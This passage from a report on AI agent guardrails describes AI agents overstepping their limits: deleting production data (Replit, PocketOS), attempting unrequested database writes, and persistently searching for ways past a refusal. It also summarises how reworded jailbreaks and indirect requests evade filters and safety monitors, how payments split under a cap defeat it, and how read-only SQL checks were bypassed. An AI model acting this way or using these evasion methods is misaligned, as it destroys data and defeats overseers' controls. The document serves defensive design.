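A cap often changes what people ask for, but tuning relies on past requests, and the cost formula for a cap assumed no such change. A customer who is refused may reword the request, and a fraudster who learns that the shop reviews refunds above $250 will ask for $250.

### Rewording the request

A filter on the request is the easiest rule to get around, even by accident. If it blocks only messages that contain "drop the table", it will miss an employee who writes "clear out the old customer list", who may want the same thing. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) gives agents prompts of this kind. One says that the nightly revenue report keeps failing and ends "Make it work again", which an agent could do by deleting the orders that cause the failure. Another begins "Tidy up prod" and names the tables the application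 uses, in a database that holds a backup alongside the live data.

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) measured how much rewording weakens a filter made of eight regular expressions for well-known attack phrases. The test used 60 attack prompts and 300 paraphrases by a model told to keep the intent and avoid the trigger words. The filter blocked 4 of 20 jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules) but only 5 of their 100 paraphrases. It blocked 2 of 8 attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions and none of their 40 paraphrases.

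These counts are small, and a filter that looks for trigger words was bound to do worse once they were removed. The result for the original wording is almost as discouraging, since the filter missed four jailbreaks in five.

Maiorano also reports that rewording didn't weaken budget controls, such as a limit on requests per second. That is only because those controls don't check the text. When the test ran slowly enough to stay under the rate limit, they blocked none of the prompts, original or reworded.

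Model judges classify requests by meaning, so they should be less sensitive to wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 647 harmful requests, each written in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Each guard's threshold was set to flag only 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged |
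|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 76% | 59% |

Gemma-4-31B, the model behind the guards, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones, so the guards were weakest on the requests the model was most likely to answer. Adding a second guard hardly helped, because the guards tended to miss the same requests. When a request was flagged if either guard flagged it, no pair beat the best single guard at the same overall false positive rate.

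Training helped more. One guard caught 24% of the harmful requests that the model would answer, and 89% after it was trained on all the wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. Karne tested chat requests without tools, and the guards had no information about any particular company's policy, so these percentages don't apply to a judge of refunds. But a customer who describes a false claim politely and indirectly may have a similar advantage.

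Rewording an agent's output can also change a guard's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a model paraphrase chatbot responses and checked whether six guards changed their verdicts. Of the responses a guard had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75%, depending on the guard, had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the responses confidently rated safe had a paraphrase rated unsafe. A small model wrote and screened the paraphrases, so some of them may have changed the meaning. Retraining on paraphrases made all six guards more consistent.

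Rewording the judge's own instructions can change its decisions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 model judges the same items under two differently worded instructions. They compared how often each judge's answers differed between the two wordings with how often they differed when the same prompt was repeated. Rewording added disagreements on all four tasks, with the largest increase when judges rated summaries from one to five. The judges were assessing text rather than an agent's actions, but a shop that rewrites its refund policy in plainer English should still test its judge again, even if the policy's meaning hasn't changed.

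Rewording can also weaken an attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts until they no longer resembled known attacks. About 16% got past a filter that looked for prompts similar to known attacks, but only 3.3% also got past the model check behind it, and 1.4% worked on the target model. In their original wording, 4.9% had worked. The synonyms may have removed part of what made the prompts effective. Karne's rewrites, by contrast, stated the same aim less openly, and the target model answered far more of them.

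### When the tool call stays the same

A check on the tool call doesn't depend on how the customer words the request. If "drop the table" and "clear out the old customer list" both lead the agent to send `DROP TABLE customers`, the parse tree check blocks both. *DRL* (2026) makes the same point about planted instructions. The software it describes sits between a model and a company database and rejects any statement that doesn't begin with `SELECT` or `WITH`, whether or not the instructions misled the model.

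A vague request leaves the agent more choice about what to do. Asked to clear out the customer list, it could drop the table, delete the rows in batches, or overwrite every name and address with blanks. It could also use the hosting company's tools to delete the storage, as the agent at PocketOS did. Each action destroys the customer data, but a check for `DROP` stops only the first. A developer protecting the list should therefore start with the tools and accounts that can reach it, not the words someone might use to ask for its deletion.

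*DRL* warns against a related mistake, assuming that the model can query only the tables it is shown. Its software shows the model only a few tables at a time, but the database connection keeps all its permissions.

### Splitting payments

A spending cap doesn't depend on wording, so an attacker has to exploit the amounts it allows. Suppose the shop lets the agent refund up to $250 without review and sets no limit on the total. A person who knows this and can get the agent to make 60 refunds a minute can take $15,000 a minute. A daily cap of $2,000 stops this after eight refunds, which take eight seconds. If the shop runs ten agents and the cap applies to each one separately, the possible loss is $20,000 a day.

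| Limits | Most a person can take |
|---|---|
| $250 per refund | $15,000 a minute |
| $250 per refund, $2,000 a day in one shared total | $2,000 a day |
| The same limits, with a separate total for each of ten agents | $20,000 a day |

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) compares this to structuring, the prohibited practice of splitting a large transaction into small ones to avoid scrutiny. The software that keeps the total has to know whose payments to add together. A cap on each customer's total fails if one person opens ten accounts. A cap on the whole shop's total avoids this, but one fraudster can use it up, and then customers owed a refund that day have to wait.

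If the spending total resets at midnight, someone can take $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. The sample budget rule in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) avoids this by adding up a team's spending over the previous 24 hours.

Separate totals easily arise when one agent passes work to another. In *AIP* (2026), a design for delegating authority between agents, a token might let the second agent spend up to 50 cents. The token records this limit but not what the agent has spent, so if the first agent issues ten such tokens, other software has to keep the total.

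When one agent hands work to another, *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, takes the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so handing over work could increase the first agent's budget. The same fault lets a refund of −$500 make room for another $500.

*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it. Adding a strict policy therefore doesn't lower the agent's limit unless any looser policies are removed.

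The limit also shouldn't depend on each agent to count correctly. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra to write SQL for a database with unwritten rules, such as a maximum of five students per adviser. When the prompt didn't state the rules, none of the 60 attempts included a check. When the prompt stated them, most attempts included a check, but only one in 60 used PostgreSQL's general protection against simultaneous changes. A few used locks instead, and one of these locked seven of the eight tables to add a single row. Kalumin and Deshpande argue that the database itself should enforce such rules, because it is the last place where software can reliably stop a bad change.

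### What a running total guarantees

If one counter covers every payment and reserves the money before each payment goes out, then the payments *a*₁, *a*₂, … , *a*ₙ in any one period satisfy

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *L*

where *L* is the limit. This holds even against an attacker who knows *L*, and few other guardrails can offer as much. But the inequality concerns only the sum, so all *n* payments could be wrong. The limit also renews itself, and a fraudster who takes $2,000 every day for a month gets $60,000 without once exceeding it.

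*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment rules, shows that a spending cap is a poor test of whether a payment is right. Its loosest policy lets an agent pay anyone up to $50,000, so every transfer within the limit counts as correct. The benchmark's middle levels also list the permitted recipients, so that some payments within the limit are wrong and can be measured.

A cap has to be large enough for legitimate payments, so it also allows wrong ones up to the same amount. *ActWithin* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may replace one payment in a planned batch. An amount cap that allows the largest legitimate replacement also allows three wrong ones of 4 units each, for a loss of 12 units. A limit of one replacement keeps the loss to 4 units. Limits on number and amount therefore work better together than either does alone.

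The $250 cap in the tuning example works less well once the fraudsters know it. In the original example, the cap let through 12 of the 20 wrong refunds, losing $1,100, and sent the other 8 to a reviewer. If all 20 are for exactly $250, the reviewer sees none of them and the loss rises to $5,000. The shop still spends $1,000 on reviewing the 200 legitimate refunds above the cap, so the total cost rises from $2,140 to $6,000.

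That is slightly more than the $5,900 the shop lost without a cap, but the comparison understates the cap's benefit, because without a cap fraudsters could ask for more than $250. Lowering the cap to $100 wouldn't help either. Twenty fraudulent refunds of $100 would cost only $2,000, but reviewing 980 legitimate refunds would cost $4,900, for a total of $6,900. The $100 cap is cheaper than the $250 cap only if there are more than 26 fraudulent refunds.

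A $2,000 daily total also limits the number of refunds. If all 20 requests arrived on one day, at most eight would go through, but all 20 could still succeed if the fraudsters spread them over three days.

### Failures of read-only checks

SQL checks have no equivalent of the running total's guarantee, and several have failed. Official advisories from 2026 describe gaps in three products that were supposed to restrict an agent to reading data:

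- In ProxySQL, a program that passes statements to a database, the read-only tool had an incomplete list of forbidden statements and judged the text differently from the way the database ran it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48774 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws.
- In its PostgreSQL connector, AWS reported an incomplete list of forbidden inputs.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes another gap in the same connector's check, which could do harm only if the database account had very broad rights.
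- In its MySQL connector, AWS reported a check that read some text differently from the database.

The developers have fixed all four flaws, and none of the advisories mentions an actual attack. For the PostgreSQL connector, though, an attacker wouldn't have needed an account. Text planted in something the user's agent processed could have been enough.

Lists of forbidden statements tend to have gaps because an attacker needs only one dangerous command that the list's writer missed. Each database has its own extra commands, and new versions add more. Many of these can change data without having an obviously dangerous name. For example, a rule by He and colleagues against `TRUNCATE` also forbids `DROP TABLE` and `DROP DATABASE`, but it doesn't cover removing a single column, so an agent could still erase every customer's email address. A proof that the agent's plan obeys the rules wouldn't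 reveal this omission.

Adding more rules may not help much. *AgentTrust* tested extra hand-written rules for cloud and infrastructure work, using one set of examples to write them and another to test them. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but accuracy on actions involving data and databases stayed at 29%. The paper promotes a model-based alternative, which is a reason for caution about this result, although it presents the extra rules as a serious attempt to make fixed rules work.

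A check that reads the text differently from the database has another problem. The check approves one meaning and the database carries out another, so even a complete list wouldn't be enough. The usual remedies each repair a different part of this:

| Gap | Parser | Permitted list | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful statement that nobody listed | no | yes | yes |
| Text that the check and the database read differently | mostly | no | yes |
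| A permitted type of statement on the wrong rows | no | no | sometimes |
| A deletion through a tool that uses another account | no | no | no |

A parser reduces misreadings only to the extent that its grammar matches that of the database version the company runs. An allowlist blocks statements nobody anticipated, provided the check covers the whole statement and not only its first word. A restricted database account, which all four advisories recommend, closes both gaps because the database applies permissions to its own parse of the statement. The account can also limit deletions to certain rows, but it cannot ensure that those are the rows the customer meant.

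### Accidents and attacks

Defenders of fixed rules reply that a rule which stops accidents is worth having, even if a determined attacker can get past it. Most of the deletions in this account, including those at Replit and PocketOS, involved no attacker. In Ye's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, one of the stronger models in the test, attempted 22 writes just to answer questions about data, and one of them changed the warehouse.

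An agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to disguise it. If it types the wrong year or forgets the `WHERE` clause, the statement still has the ordinary form that a simple rule can recognise. *CARE* (2026) found a similar pattern for shell commands. On commands based on published exploits, which contain many stock destructive phrases, a keyword rule scored 81.5 on F1 (a combination of precision and recall, where 100 is perfect), compared with 66.3 for a guard that also read the context. On disguised commands, the context-reading guard scored 88.6, the highest of all the methods tested.

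The same defence works for spending caps. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for online services, notes that a buggy agent without limits could use up its whole budget. In its tests, spending rules cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded under these rules, mainly because the rest would have exceeded the budget. Some of the blocked purchases may have been useful, so the $150 can't all be counted as waste prevented.

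Accidents and attacks therefore call for different tests of a rule. Replaying the agent's ordinary work with some typical mistakes added is a fair test for accidents. A catch rate on a fixed set of examples is little use for judging protection against attacks, because an attacker will choose whatever the rule misses. The company should instead assume that the attacker knows the rule and ask how much damage is still possible. With a shared daily total, the shop can lose at most $2,000 a day. Using an account without permission to drop tables also sets a clear limit on the damage. A list of forbidden words doesn't, though it may still catch nearly every careless `DROP TABLE`.

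The distinction is less clear for a persistent agent such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which may keep trying after a refusal. Such an agent has no harmful goal, but it searches for a way past the rule much as an attacker would, so a company that uses one should apply the stricter test.

The defenders' reply also assumes that the rule supplements other limits. ProxySQL's documentation described its tool as read-only. An administrator who relied on that description might have given the tool an account with write access, leaving the faulty check as the only protection for the data.
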